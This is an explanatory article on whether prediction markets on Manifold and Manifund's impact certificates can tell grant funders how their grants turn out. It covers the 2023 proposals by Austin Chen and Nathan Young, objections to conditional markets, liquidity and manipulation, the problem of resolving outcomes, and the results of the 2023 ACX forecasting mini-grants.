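# Prediction markets on Manifund grants as feedback for funders

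## How Manifund and Manifold work, and the 2023 proposals to bet on grants

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Manifold is a website, founded in December 2021, where anyone can open such a market in play money. Manifund is a US charity that grew out of Manifold and funds projects in public, many of them in AI safety. In 2023, people around the two organisations discussed having traders bet on what a grant would achieve, so that funders could compare the odds with what happened. Austin Chen, who co-founded both organisations, suggested that grantees open markets on their own goals. Nathan Young, a forecaster, wanted markets to choose the grants. Neither idea has become regular practice at Manifund.

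### The two organisations

On Manifold, a new user receives 1,000 units of mana (written Ṁ), play money that users can't exchange for cash. In a yes-or-no market, traders buy YES or NO shares. Each share on the correct side eventually pays Ṁ1, and the others pay nothing. A trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening expects to gain Ṁ0.10 on each YES share she buys at Ṁ0.50, and her buying raises the price. When no trader expects to profit from moving the price further, the price is their joint estimate of the event's probability. If few people trade and the market holds little mana, a single bet can set that estimate.

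The person who writes a question on Manifold also decides its outcome, which is called resolving it. The creator may use personal judgement, so "Will I enjoy moving to Miami" is a legitimate question. James Grugett, one of Manifold's three founders, recalls that almost everyone they told about the idea thought it was crazy, except Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and funded them through its grants programme, ACX Grants. The founders warned at the launch that a creator could judge dishonestly. Moderators can now overturn a resolution in exceptional cases.

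For a time, Manifold let traders turn mana into charitable donations at Ṁ100 to the dollar, and Manifund's legal entity, Manifold for Charity, originally handled those donations. When Manifold applied for money to the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, its application already proposed bets on charities' results. For example, the Against Malaria Foundation might ask traders whether a follow-up survey would find at least 40% of its bednets still in use after three months.

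The fund granted $500,000 around April 2022, as Chen recounts in *What happened to impact markets* (2026). Manifund got its own website in January 2023 for an ACX funding round that used impact certificates, which are tradable shares in the credit for a charitable project. The team then had nothing to do for six months while the projects ran, and took up regranting during that time.

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. Manifund started with 14 regrantors, each with a budget of $50,000 to $400,000. The regrantor picks a project and writes up the reasons, and Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its mission before sending the money. Applicants can also post proposals for any donor to fund. Manifund publishes the names, the amount and the regrantor's write-up, partly so that regrantors build up a track record. In a 2023 application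 for funding, Manifund said it wanted to raise the budgets of regrantors who performed well, which requires some way to identify them. By Manifund's count, it has now funded 520 projects with $18 million, of which $5.64 million went through regrantors.

Chen still spent about 30% of his time on Manifold in 2023. He left its team on 2 April 2024 to focus on Manifund, and explained why in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*

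### What funders do not find out

A funder decides on a grant once, based on a proposal and perhaps some conversations. The result comes a year or more later, if at all. By then nobody can check how likely the funder thought success was, because nobody wrote down a probability.

Jack Lewars (2026), in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, claims that most donors in effective altruism, the movement many of Manifund's donors come from, never learn whether their grants worked. He describes a grantee that reported 20 policy recommendations as a success but conceded, when pressed, that governments had acted on only a fifth of them, some only in part. Lewars sells monitoring advice to large donors, so he has a financial interest in this claim, but grantmakers have said similar things about themselves. In *What processes do you have for monitoring the outcome/impact of grants?*, a manager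 of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund admitted that they don't normally forecast grant outcomes "because operationalization is hard and scary". Operationalization here means turning a hope for a project into a yes-or-no question that someone can answer later.

Some large funders record probabilities. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviews 2,850 predictions by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation now named Coefficient Giving. Of the 1,345 that were ready for scoring, staff had marked 743 true or false. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), from the charity evaluator GiveWell, covers 660 of its forecasts, 198 of which had results.

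Two measures help in judging such a record. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% should come true. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome,

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is each stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

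Suppose a funder makes ten grants and five succeed. A forecaster who gave every grant a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but her forecasts don't help the funder choose between grants. A second forecaster gave five grants an 80% chance, and four of them succeeded. She gave the other five a 20% chance, and one succeeded. Eight of her forecasts missed by 0.2 and two missed by 0.8, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Since she is also perfectly calibrated, her better score comes entirely from distinguishing good prospects from bad ones.

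Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Prieto found that they were fairly well calibrated but not very good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, and he notes that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. The staff member who made a prediction usually scored it too. A public market would bring in forecasters other than the grant's investigator and let anyone see the odds. Self-scoring would still be a problem if the grantee wrote and resolved the question.

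### Chen's suggestion, and his doubts about it

Replying online to Young's plan, Chen suggested that grantees could set up markets on their own outcomes, such as whether the project, if funded, will publish a paper that receives more than ten citations within a year. He reasoned that this might clarify exactly what the grantees were trying to achieve.

To write a question like the one in the example, a grantee has to commit to a product (a paper), a measure (citations), a threshold and a deadline. This happens before anybody bets, so a funder could get much of the benefit by having grantees fill in a form. Lewars does roughly that, having grantees give a probability for each target before they receive the money. One climate advocacy group gave itself a 25% chance of protecting a federal loan subsidy and 60% for a set of tax credits. He finds that the probabilities help him spot overconfident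 fundraisers, and also cautious ones who list only what they are sure to achieve. Traders could add a second opinion from people who do not need the grant.

If a project gets no money, its "if funded" market should cancel and return everyone's stake. However, Manifold now lets only moderators and staff cancel markets, and it tells creators not to count on cancellation.

Chen was lukewarm about how much a funder would learn. A prediction market produces a percentage, and he doubted that any prediction mechanism could match the written report that ACX Grants had published on its grantees after a year. A later report in the same series, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, describes a case that supports his view. A small team made a statistical method for complex clinical trials about seven orders of magnitude more efficient and showed it to drug regulators, then switched to AI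 safety research after GPT-4 came out. A market on whether regulators would adopt the method would probably have resolved NO, and a funder who read only the resolution would not have learned about the efficiency gain or the team's change of direction.

Chen also doubted that the markets would help with what he considers the hard part of grantmaking, which is finding the few projects that turn out orders of magnitude better than the rest. His examples from ACX Grants were a land-valuation start-up called Valuebase, a group working on the drug oxfendazole, and Manifold itself, each of which went on to raise millions. A market on whether a paper will reach ten citations cannot distinguish one that gets eleven from one that founds a field. Higher thresholds would help only if the outliers could be spotted in advance. Someone in the thread asked Chen whether anyone had sensed at the time which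 projects they would be. If nobody had, traders would have had little to go on either.

Chen also proposed addressing the shortage of good questions with a kind of Nobel Prize for AI safety, awarded in retrospect, which would give forecasters something concrete to predict. His doubts had grown by the time he left Manifold. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, he wrote that yes-or-no markets provide too little information to guide decisions, that good questions take a lot of work to write, and that even Manifold's own team had failed to use its markets to make decisions.

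### Young's regrantor

Young's plan was much more ambitious. He wanted Manifund to have one regrantor whose budget followed prediction market odds. He based the idea on futarchy, a system proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. *Summary and Takeaways* (Lizka, 2021) explains that under futarchy, a government would adopt or drop policies based on prediction markets. Young thought Manifund was a good place to try this because it had close ties to a prediction market and a team that built things quickly. The markets could be advisory at first.

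This method depends on conditional markets, in which a bet counts only if a stated condition is met. For each project, traders forecast an agreed metric twice, once assuming the project gets the grant and once assuming it does not. The regrantor takes the difference between the two forecasts, perhaps divides it by the size of the grant, ranks the projects by the result, and funds them in order until the budget runs out.

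Take two invented projects, with success on the same metric:

| | Chance if funded | Chance if not funded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Project B | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

A funder who looked only at the chance of success would pick A, even though A will very probably succeed anyway and the grant does far more for B. Chen's sample question includes the condition "if funded", so it would produce only the left-hand column. In 2026 FutureSearch used AI to forecast how much being funded would change real proposals' chances of success.

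Cost can reverse the ranking again. If A asks for $10,000 and B asks for $100,000, A gains 2 points per $10,000 and B gains 1.5.

Young preferred to put both forecasts into one market with four outcomes. For project B the prices might be 30% for funded and successful, 20% for funded and unsuccessful, 22.5% for unfunded and successful, and 27.5% for unfunded and unsuccessful. The chance of success is then 30 / (30 + 20) = 60% if the project is funded and 22.5 / (22.5 + 27.5) = 45% if it is not.

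### Conditional odds and causal effects

The most damaging objection came from Lizka, who had described the problem in an earlier post. The odds in a conditional market reflect both what a decision would cause and what it would reveal. Suppose a company runs one market on its share price if it keeps an unpopular chief executive, and another on the price if it does not. Traders may reason that a board which keeps such a person must have learned something very good about them. They would then bid up the "keeps" market, making the chief executive look like an asset even if they are terrible at the job.

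Grants have the same structure, and the distortion can be large. For example, a project might be equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of success, or weak, with a 20% chance, and funding might not change either chance. A regrantor interviews the team, and funds strong projects 80% of the time and weak ones 20% of the time. Traders who know this should put the chance of success at 60% if the project is funded (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%) and 30% if it isn't (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20%). Young's formula would credit the grant with this 30-point difference, even though the grant has no effect.

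Lizka thought classic futarchy escapes the problem because the market makes the decision, so the decision does not reveal an official's private knowledge. Another participant in the thread doubted this, and the point is still disputed. Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that handing the decision to the market does not help, and gives an example with two coins. A trader is certain that coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and thinks there is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organisers will flip only the coin whose contract ends at the higher price, pay $1 on heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. A is the better coin to flip, but she should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back, and if they discover that it always lands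 heads, she will win for sure.

A commenter on that essay replied that the reasoning is weaker when a trader's own bid might cause the flip, so the market may misprice unlikely options but still rank the best one first. Hanson also rejects Dynomight's conclusion. According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, his standard answer is to let the market make the decision or let the decision-makers trade, which he thinks makes such distortions rare.

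Manifund does not need to wait for that argument to be settled. Young's markets were to begin as advice, and Hanson himself wrote in 2013 that prices in advisory markets can be seriously distorted when decision-makers know things that traders do not. Regrantors are such decision-makers, since Manifund picks them for their contacts and expertise. Dynomight recommends treating conditional odds like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically. A funder could get less distorted estimates by choosing some grants at random and counting only the bets on those, but would give up the regrantor's judgement on every grant in the lottery.

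Young accepted Lizka's point, and had already listed the problem in his proposal. His example was that the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra might apply for a grant to work on global health mainly in worlds where AI alignment was already solved, so the odds would make the grant look better than it is in our world. He thought there were bigger bottlenecks to deal with first.

### Metrics, delay and manipulation

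The metric was surely one of those bottlenecks. Young offered three candidates: the later price of a project's impact certificates, a score from a community or a panel of experts after five to ten years, or a vote on whether the grant should have been made. Lizka thought the problem was harder than he suggested, because a usable metric has to fit very different grants and account for their cost, and the value of some grants lies in things outsiders cannot see, such as how much one person learned. With a vote in five years, a sensible trader would bet on how the voters' beliefs and biases might shift. Young answered that his plan should not have to meet such a high standard, since a trial could be a single $50,000 budget with a safeguard against obviously crazy or corrupt grants. That is a fair defence of an experiment, but a funder would learn little about the grants from a trial with a poor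 metric.

Young pointed out that Open Philanthropy's grants probably often take five years to show results too, and asked whether Lizka also held this against the foundation. Prieto's data offer him some support, since staff's long-range forecasts were about as accurate as their short-range ones. However, only 13% of the forecasts were for four or more years ahead, and staff chose what to forecast. Traders, unlike salaried grantmakers, also have a financial reason to avoid long waits, because a 10% return is attractive after one year but comes to less than 2% a year over five. Another participant observed that anyone improving a mechanism by trial and error needs to see the errors sooner than that.

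Young dismissed the fear of manipulation. He knew of no case like the one critics feared, and he argued that all bets on Manifold are public and that other traders profit by correcting a false price. He vaguely recalled someone buying cinema tickets to rig a market on a film, but thought that pushing up a grant's final metric in the same way would likely be a good thing. This holds only as far as the metric is good. Ten citations from friends would settle Chen's sample question without improving the research. Young's plan would also have awarded real dollars based on play-money prices. Users can buy mana, so an applicant for $50,000 could have found it worthwhile to lose some manipulating the price, particularly in a market with few other traders.

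Hanson's later post *Advisory Futarchy*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes a slower route for cautious executives, who can mostly ignore the markets' advice at first and give it more weight as its record improves. Young later put a notice above his proposal saying that it contained fundamental errors but was worth leaving up. He wrote that he had started with a solution and looked for a problem to fit it, and that Chen was right to begin with the problems grantmakers already have. He had dictated the plan, edited it for about an hour, and left it to anyone who wanted to build it.

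## Markets that people opened on funded projects

Since 2022, individual users have opened prediction markets on particular Manifund projects, usually with fewer than ten traders. Most of these markets were about whether a project would get money, and very few were about what it would do with the money. No standing programme opens a market on every grant, and the information Manifund publishes about each grant does not include one.

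### Bets on who gets the money

In July 2022, Sempere offered in *I will bet on your success on Manifold Markets* to bet on any market that people opened about their own projects. He expected to bet mostly against success, because he thinks project owners are too optimistic. Owners would get a rough probability that their project would succeed. Sempere argued that even an imperfect market can distinguish a 5% chance from a 50% one. His examples of similar earlier markets included ones on a thesis deadline, a job search and two grant applications. At least three people took up the offer, one with a market on whether they would start a blog that month.

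Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding on Manifund?* covered more Manifund projects than any other single market. It had a separate yes-or-no answer for each project, which would resolve YES if the project reached its minimum on Manifund by the end of 2024. Only one person traded, betting Ṁ2 and making Ṁ1. Before the resolution, the price was 54% for a project called "News through prediction markets" and still at the starting 50% for the others. Nine of the 20 listed answers resolved YES, including the news project, and eleven resolved NO. The Brier score across those answers was 0.248, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% on every project.

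A second market on the same round was closer to a forecast of whether projects would succeed. Manifold's *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back* depended on whether later funders paid more than the original price, which they would presumably do only for a project that had gone well. Eight traders bet Ṁ199. A platform for migrants to start small businesses stood at 75%, and the 19 other listed projects were still at 50%.

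One user opened Manifold's *What percentage of Meridian Visiting Researcher Programs full proposals will receive Open Phil funding?* Researchers on a visiting programme in Cambridge had submitted the proposals to Open Philanthropy's call for technical AI safety work, and the market resolved at 25%. Another user opened *Will a zkML project get >$10,000 of funding on Manifund*, a Manifold market on whether anyone working on cryptographic proofs for machine learning would raise more than $10,000 on Manifund by the end of 2025. Two traders put the chance at 65%.

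| Market | What traders forecast | Traders | Mana bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants 2024 minimum funding | Fundraising | 1 | Ṁ2 |
| ACX Grants certificates bought back | Resale price | 8 | Ṁ199 |
| Meridian proposals | A funder's decisions | 9 | about Ṁ1,200 |
| Cryptographic proofs project | Fundraising | 2 | Ṁ20 |

The closest thing to a systematic programme was unconnected to Manifund and run by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better decisions. In 2022 it had money from the FTX Future Fund to regrant and received more than 630 applications. It offered each of its 37 finalists a market on Manifold, and 28 accepted. Traders bet on whether Clearer Thinking would give the project any money at all. The organisers expected to fund about half. They offered $10,000 in prizes to the 20 most profitable traders and $3,000 for the 12 arguments or pieces of information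 that most changed their minds about whom to fund.

The information prize was probably more useful to the funder, which has little need for a forecast of its own decision. Some applications contained material for a better question. Clearer Thinking's market *Will we fund "Identifying good AI governance behaviours"?* was about an application for $49,797 for an Australian project. The applicant suggested that an explicit mention of advanced AI in the next version of Australia's AI safety or ethics policy would be a sign of impact, which anyone could check later. Traders could have bet on whether this would happen if the project was funded, and Clearer Thinking would have had a forecast of the project's effect. However, traders would have had to wait for the Australian government to release the policy, whereas Clearer Thinking planned to finish its assessments by 28 September.

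Manifund reviews its past AI safety grants in prose. *Regranting in 2026* describes a $190,000 grant that the regrantor Dan Hendrycks made in January 2024 to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate, who used it to pay consultants for 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge. The dataset became the standard benchmark for research on making AI models unlearn such knowledge. A market price from January 2024 would have shown how likely this success looked then.

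### How one bet sets the price

A trader on Manifold does not have to find someone to take the other side of her bet. She trades with an automatic market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and sets the price with a formula. A user's post on Manifold (2025) quotes the documentation:

yᵖ × n¹⁻ᵖ = k

P = pn / (pn + (1 − p)y)

Here y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool, P is the price of YES, k is a constant, and p is a parameter that lets a market open at any probability without leaving shares unused. With p = 0.5, each trade keeps y × n constant, and the price is n / (y + n). Manifold fixes p at 0.5 in markets with several answers.

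Suppose the pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, so their product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. A trader spends Ṁ50 on YES. The program turns her money into 50 YES and 50 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now has 150 of each. It then gives her YES shares until the product is 10,000 again, which leaves 10,000 / 150 = 66.7 YES shares in the pool. She receives 83.3, and the new price is 150 / (150 + 66.7) = 69%. The library *prediction_market*, which reimplements the formula, includes a test with the same bet at twice the size, where Ṁ100 against 200 shares of each kind buys 166 shares, rounded down.

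With 1,000 shares of each kind, the same Ṁ50 would have moved the price only to 52%. Prices in the minimum-funding market were much easier to move, because its pool of Ṁ770 had to cover every project on the list. If there were about 30 projects, each had roughly 25 shares of each kind. A Ṁ2 bet would then move a price from 50% to 54%, as the one trader's bet did, and a Ṁ50 bet would have moved it to 90%. A new user could have done that to 20 projects with the Ṁ1,000 that Manifold gives at sign-up.

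A small pool also gives people little reason to trade. Someone who knew that a project would reach its minimum could win at most Ṁ25 from a pool of that size, however much they bet, unless other traders bet against them. At the rate Manifold once used for charitable donations, that is 25 cents. Few people would read a grant proposal carefully for that amount, which probably helps explain why most prices stayed at 50%.

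Young's answer to the fear of manipulation is that other traders will correct a false price, but this works only in a busy market. One commenter on *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity* argued that the speed of the correction is what matters, and in a market with one or two traders, a false price could last until the market resolves.

A funder could subsidise trading by adding mana to a market's liquidity pool. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, anyone who does this should expect to lose some of the mana, and loses more the further the price moves afterwards. Nobody can withdraw the mana early, because people used to subsidise a market, bet in it and then take the subsidy back to inflate their profits. In markets with several answers, part of a late subsidy disappears. The post on Manifold gives the example of a market with three answers at 80%, 10% and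 10%, where adding Ṁ1,000 raises the pool's value by only Ṁ377. A funder should therefore add the mana at the start, or open a separate market for each grant.

For a well-informed trader to be able to earn up to $50 on each project, a funder would need Ṁ5,000 per market at the old donation rate. That is about $26,000 for all 520 projects that Manifund has funded, compared with $18 million in grants. But even a large pool of play money may not attract the people who know most about a project. Clearer Thinking paid its prizes in dollars, which cost about $460 per market.

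### Accuracy and the number of traders

A useful price seems to need fairly few traders. Manifold's *Calibration* reports that calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders, and quotes a study in which 16 were enough. Manifold gives its overall Brier score as 0.173, based on a sample of 91,000 trades on yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders. None of the four markets in the table above had 15 traders. Manifold had not yet analysed how the size of the pool affects accuracy.

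Comparisons between sites suggest that larger crowds forecast more accurately, though they can't isolate the effect of crowd size. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* covers 64 questions that appeared on both Manifold and Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of betting. Metaculus had a mean Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107 (lower is better). Metaculus usually had many more forecasters on a question, but it also combines their forecasts differently, and the questions were not a random sample.

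*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) is more relevant to grants, because its author broke the results down by trading volume, by time and by topic. The measure is the Brier skill score,

skill = 1 − BS / (b(1 − b))

where BS is the Brier score and b is the base rate, meaning the share of markets in the group that resolved YES. A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who gives every question the base rate scores 0, and a negative score is worse than that. Markets with little trading scored close to 0. Most of the improvement came with the first Ṁ1,000 of volume, and the author suggests relying only on markets with at least Ṁ350. Of the four markets in the table, only the one on Meridian's proposals passes.

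Three of the topics resemble grants, and especially Chen's idea of having grantees open markets on their own goals:

| Topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at the midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Personal goals | 1,719 | 46% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| New Year's resolutions for 2024 | 6,082 | 16% | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

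Funders decide whether to fund a project at the start, when market prices are least accurate. Early prices on Manifold cluster around 50%, but only 16% of the New Year's resolutions succeeded, so assuming that most people fail would have been more accurate than relying on the early prices. This fits Sempere's plan to bet against people's projects. By the time prices become accurate, a funder can often learn just as much by asking the grantee how the project is going. Mid-project prices could still be useful to a funder who pays in instalments.

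These results are flawed because the author dropped markets with fewer than three traders or a lifespan under seven days, and, as a commenter pointed out, nobody knows either fact when a market opens. The author agreed and decided to hide the post after finding the problem hard to fix. The filter also removed the thinnest markets, so it would have excluded two of the four in the table.

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) reports that public prediction markets now handle billions of dollars a month, but about 90% of the volume on Kalshi, one of the largest, is on sports. Growth in betting overall may therefore not bring more traders to markets on grants.

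### Deciding whether a project succeeded

Even a market with many traders needs someone to judge the outcome. ACX Grants funded a campaign for approval voting in Seattle, which lets voters support as many candidates as they like. According to Astral Codex Ten, the measure qualified for the November 2022 ballot. The city council then added a rival proposal for instant-runoff voting, where voters rank the candidates, and three council members said they hoped neither would pass. The rival narrowly passed, and Seattle will use it in 2027. Scott Alexander found it confusing to evaluate whether the grant had succeeded.

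The answer depends on the question's wording. A market on whether voters would pass the funded measure would have resolved NO, and one on whether Seattle would adopt a new voting method would have resolved YES. Nobody could yet settle a market on whether the grant improved the city's elections. The grantee finds it hard to say whether the new system is better, or even what to measure, and suggests looking at how close the general election results are in November 2027.

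Narrow criteria make a question easier to resolve, but they miss what a project achieves after a change of plan, as with the clinical-trials team that switched to AI safety. Manifund supported Neuronpedia when it was a game. According to *Regranting in 2026*, it later became open-source infrastructure for studying the inside of AI models, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it. A YES resolution can be just as uninformative. Another ACX grantee surveyed the public about trials that deliberately infect volunteers and published a paper as planned, but Alexander, who likes the paper, can't tell whether it will change anyone's mind.

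The creator of the Meridian market set more careful rules than most. An offer of funding counted even if the researcher turned it down, and a researcher who did not reply counted as unfunded. Of eight proposals, Open Philanthropy had accepted two and rejected three. Two were still pending, and the creator could not determine the status of the last. If that proposal had received an offer, the share would have been three in eight, or 37.5%, and the answer "Above 30%" should have resolved YES instead of NO. Counting researchers who did not reply as unfunded let the market close on time, but traders were then betting partly on who would answer the creator's messages.

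Chen's market *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* avoids the problem of criteria by resolving to his subjective feeling after two years. He can always give an answer, and no trader can prove him wrong. A funder could resolve a market on a grant the same way, by asking the regrantor two years later whether she is glad she made it. This would allow for a change of plan like Neuronpedia's. However, traders would be predicting the regrantor's opinion, and she has an interest in thinking well of her own grants.

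An outside judge would not have that interest, but a suitable one may not exist. One ACX grantee reported progress towards making human eggs and sperm in the laboratory, and Alexander noted that the only evaluator he trusted to understand the update had recently started a competing company. The judge may also be unavailable when the market has to be resolved. On Manifold, traders bet on whether the US government would announce the closure of its AI Safety Institute in 2025 if Trump won the election. The government renamed and reorganised the institute, and a moderator resolved the market NO. A trader objected that the new body was arguably no longer about safety, and that the moderator should have waited for the creator or cancelled the market. This dispute arose even though the market had 65 traders and Ṁ43,000 of volume.

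The remaining option is to agree on the terms in advance. While negotiating a bet in 2026, Chen proposed that Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs the online forum LessWrong, would receive more than $50,000 in donations from Anthropic employees within a year of the company's stock market listing. He would pay $4,000 if he lost and receive $1,000 if he won, so his side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of winning above 80%.

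They also had to decide who counted as an employee. Chen agreed to include only people who worked at Anthropic when they donated. He thought counting all Anthropic shares that ended up with Lightcone made more sense, but saw that this would raise odd cases, such as an outside donor whose wealth is mostly Anthropic stock. He nominated Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to judge anything they had overlooked, and was happy to rely on trust instead of having a third party hold the money. He then copied the terms into a Manifold market and asked the other person to confirm them in writing. They had to settle these details even though the question was about a sum of money, which is much easier to define than the success of a research project.

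Chen had also suggested a contract that would pay 1% of whatever Lightcone received, at a price of $600. It would return $500 if donations came to $50,000 and $2,000 if they reached $200,000. For a funder, such a contract has an advantage over a yes-or-no market because its price reflects how large the result might be, so an outlier counts for more than a project that barely passes a threshold.

### Grantees who write, trade in or resolve their own markets

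A grantee who opens a market on her own project normally also resolves it. She can choose an easy target, buy YES shares, and later resolve a doubtful result as YES. Her main incentive is to impress funders, since the mana she could win is trivial. In a pool with 100 shares of each kind, a Ṁ50 bet on YES raises the displayed probability from 50% to 69%.

Banning grantees from trading could make prices less accurate, because grantees often know more than anyone else about how their projects are going. Insider trading is generally accepted on Manifold. In his farewell, Chen thanked its users for, among other things, "insider trading up the wazoo". But other people may not trade if they expect to lose to someone who already knows the answer. A grantee could also buy NO shares in her own project, and would then profit if she failed. This hardly matters at the stakes on Manifold, but it would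 if a funder paid large cash prizes.

People who ran markets on grants handled these conflicts differently. The creator of the minimum-funding market promised not to trade in it. Clearer Thinking barred its own team from winning prizes, because the team's decisions resolved the markets, and prohibited traders from colluding to pass profits to one another. Its terms did not exclude the applicants. A trader could also buy YES and then post an argument for the project, which might earn her a $250 prize as well as a profit on the bet. Clearer Thinking may not have minded this, because it wanted the arguments.

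A funder who wanted markets on grantees' goals could approve each question before paying the grant, appoint someone other than the grantee to resolve it, and require the grantee to disclose her trades. Sempere's offer would add a skeptical trader with no stake in the project. Without several such traders, the grantee may be one of only two people trading, and the price will mostly reflect her own opinion, which the funder could learn by asking her.

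## Impact certificates: pricing a project's success with real money

People had little reason to trade in the play-money markets on Manifund projects, because the most they could win was worth so little. With impact certificates, an investor pays real money for part of a project at the start and profits if a funder later decides that the project did enough good. Manifund ran three main rounds of impact certificates in 2023 and 2024.

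### From founder to retroactive funder

Manifund's *Impact certificates* gives an invented example. A research team needs $5,000 to build a model that forecasts pandemics. Investors bid for shares in an auction, and each bid includes an amount and a valuation, which is the price the bidder puts on the whole project. One investor, Ivan, pays $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000, so he owns half of the project. Other investors contribute the rest of the money, and the team starts work.

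Investors can trade their shares while the work goes on. Three months later, the model has helped hospitals respond to an outbreak. A foundation values this at $18,000 and offers to buy all the shares, so Ivan sells his half for $9,000, a profit of $6,000. If the foundation had thought the model useless, he would have lost his $3,000. The foundation is the retroactive funder, because it pays only after seeing the results.

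Every successful bidder buys shares at the valuation of the lowest successful bid. Suppose investors bid $1,000 at a $10,000 valuation, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. The first three bids total $6,000, enough to buy the whole project at the third bidder's valuation, so all three buy shares at that valuation. If the bids fall short of the founder's minimum, nobody pays and the project gets nothing. Founders can also keep some shares and sell them to the retroactive funder.

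### What the price forecasts

Suppose a retroactive funder would pay W for a success and nothing for a failure, and the chance of success is p. Ignoring risk and delay, an investor should value the whole project at

V = p × W

A project with a 50% chance of earning $40,000 is worth $20,000 to investors, and so is one with a 2% chance of earning $1 million. Certificates therefore reward the rare large success that Chen thought yes-or-no markets would miss. But a funder who sees a price of $20,000 cannot tell which kind of project it is, whereas a prediction market would show 50% for one and 2% for the other.

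The certificate's price also determines whether the project happens. On Manifold, a trader who expects a project to fail can buy NO shares, which lowers the displayed probability without changing the project's budget. With a certificate, that trader can only decline to buy. The price therefore mostly reflects the views of optimists, whose money funds the work.

Investors are also forecasting a funder's opinion. *Manifund prediction markets but charity*, a blog post by someone who invested in the 2024 round, points out that Ivan bets on what the foundation will think of the model's impact, which may differ from the impact itself. The foundation neither did the work nor took the risk, but the post argues that its $18,000 is useful because Ivan gets his money back and can fund something else. This depends on investors trusting that someone will pay, since a funder can benefit from finished work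 without paying for it.

### The 2023 forecasting mini-grants

Scott Alexander set the rules of the first round in Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*. Only accredited investors (people with more than $1 million or a high income) could take part. Founders had until 1 September to do as much as they could. Alexander planned to spend at most $20,000 and divide it in proportion to the projects' judged values. For example, three projects judged to be worth $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000 would receive $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. A certificate's payout would therefore have depended partly on how well the other projects did, so its price would have been a poor forecast of its own project's value.

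Alexander offered each project the median of five judges' valuations. According to Astral Codex Ten, investors had put $33,220 into 18 projects, and only one made a profit at the median valuations. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked. This increased the total judged value from $21,125 to $31,125, or from 64 to 94 cents per dollar invested. The opening prices implied that the projects were worth $45,000 in total, which was about 45% too high even compared with the raised total.

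In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Chen objected that one project distorted these figures. Investors had spent $8,000 on a project to subsidise markets on Polymarket, a real-money prediction site, and $7,400 of that came from a member of the founder's family. Chen thought this was closer to a founder keeping shares than to an outsider judging the project good. Excluding that investment, he calculated that investors spent about $26,000 and got back between 82 cents and $1.20 on the dollar. The adjustment is reasonable, but it slightly overstates the return because Chen left the project's judged value in the total.

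The results for single projects varied much more. These figures are for all the shares in a project, worked out where necessary from what investors paid and received:

| Project | Opening valuation | Final offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality classes at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students | about $5,000 | $9,200 |
| Manifolio, a calculator for the size of bets on Manifold | about $5,300 | $9,200 |
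| A paper on forecasts of long-run effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

OPTIC and Manifolio made a profit only because of the raised offers. Chen had invested in Manifolio and was also a judge and one of the final donors. Alexander decided not to worry about this, partly because the round was a test and partly because Chen was still giving away money overall.

The Maryland classes returned 25 times the investment. Their founder, Max Morawski, expected about ten students and got 60. He had sold all his shares for $300, so his investor got the whole profit. Even in hindsight, the judges had to guess at the classes' value. Alexander roughly estimated it at $100,000, based on how many students might stay committed to effective altruism and what they might later donate. Most judges chose between $5,000 and $10,000. One reader thought it close to parody that a panel of rationalists had found teaching rationality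 so valuable without seeing any final outcomes. Alexander replied that a class of 60 was far better than he would have expected from the proposal, and that waiting for students to graduate and build careers would have taken too long for a test.

Judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's project, an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four of the five recommended fairly small sums. The fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, then Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, recommended $50,000 because he saw a 5–10% chance that the project would be worth more than $1 million. The median recommendation was $1,000, whereas the mean would have been at least $10,000. Taking the median protects a funder from one eccentric judge, but it also excludes the long shots that certificates are supposed to reward. Alexander felt the round had failed Mehta, whose project was unfinished, so he offered him and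 his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

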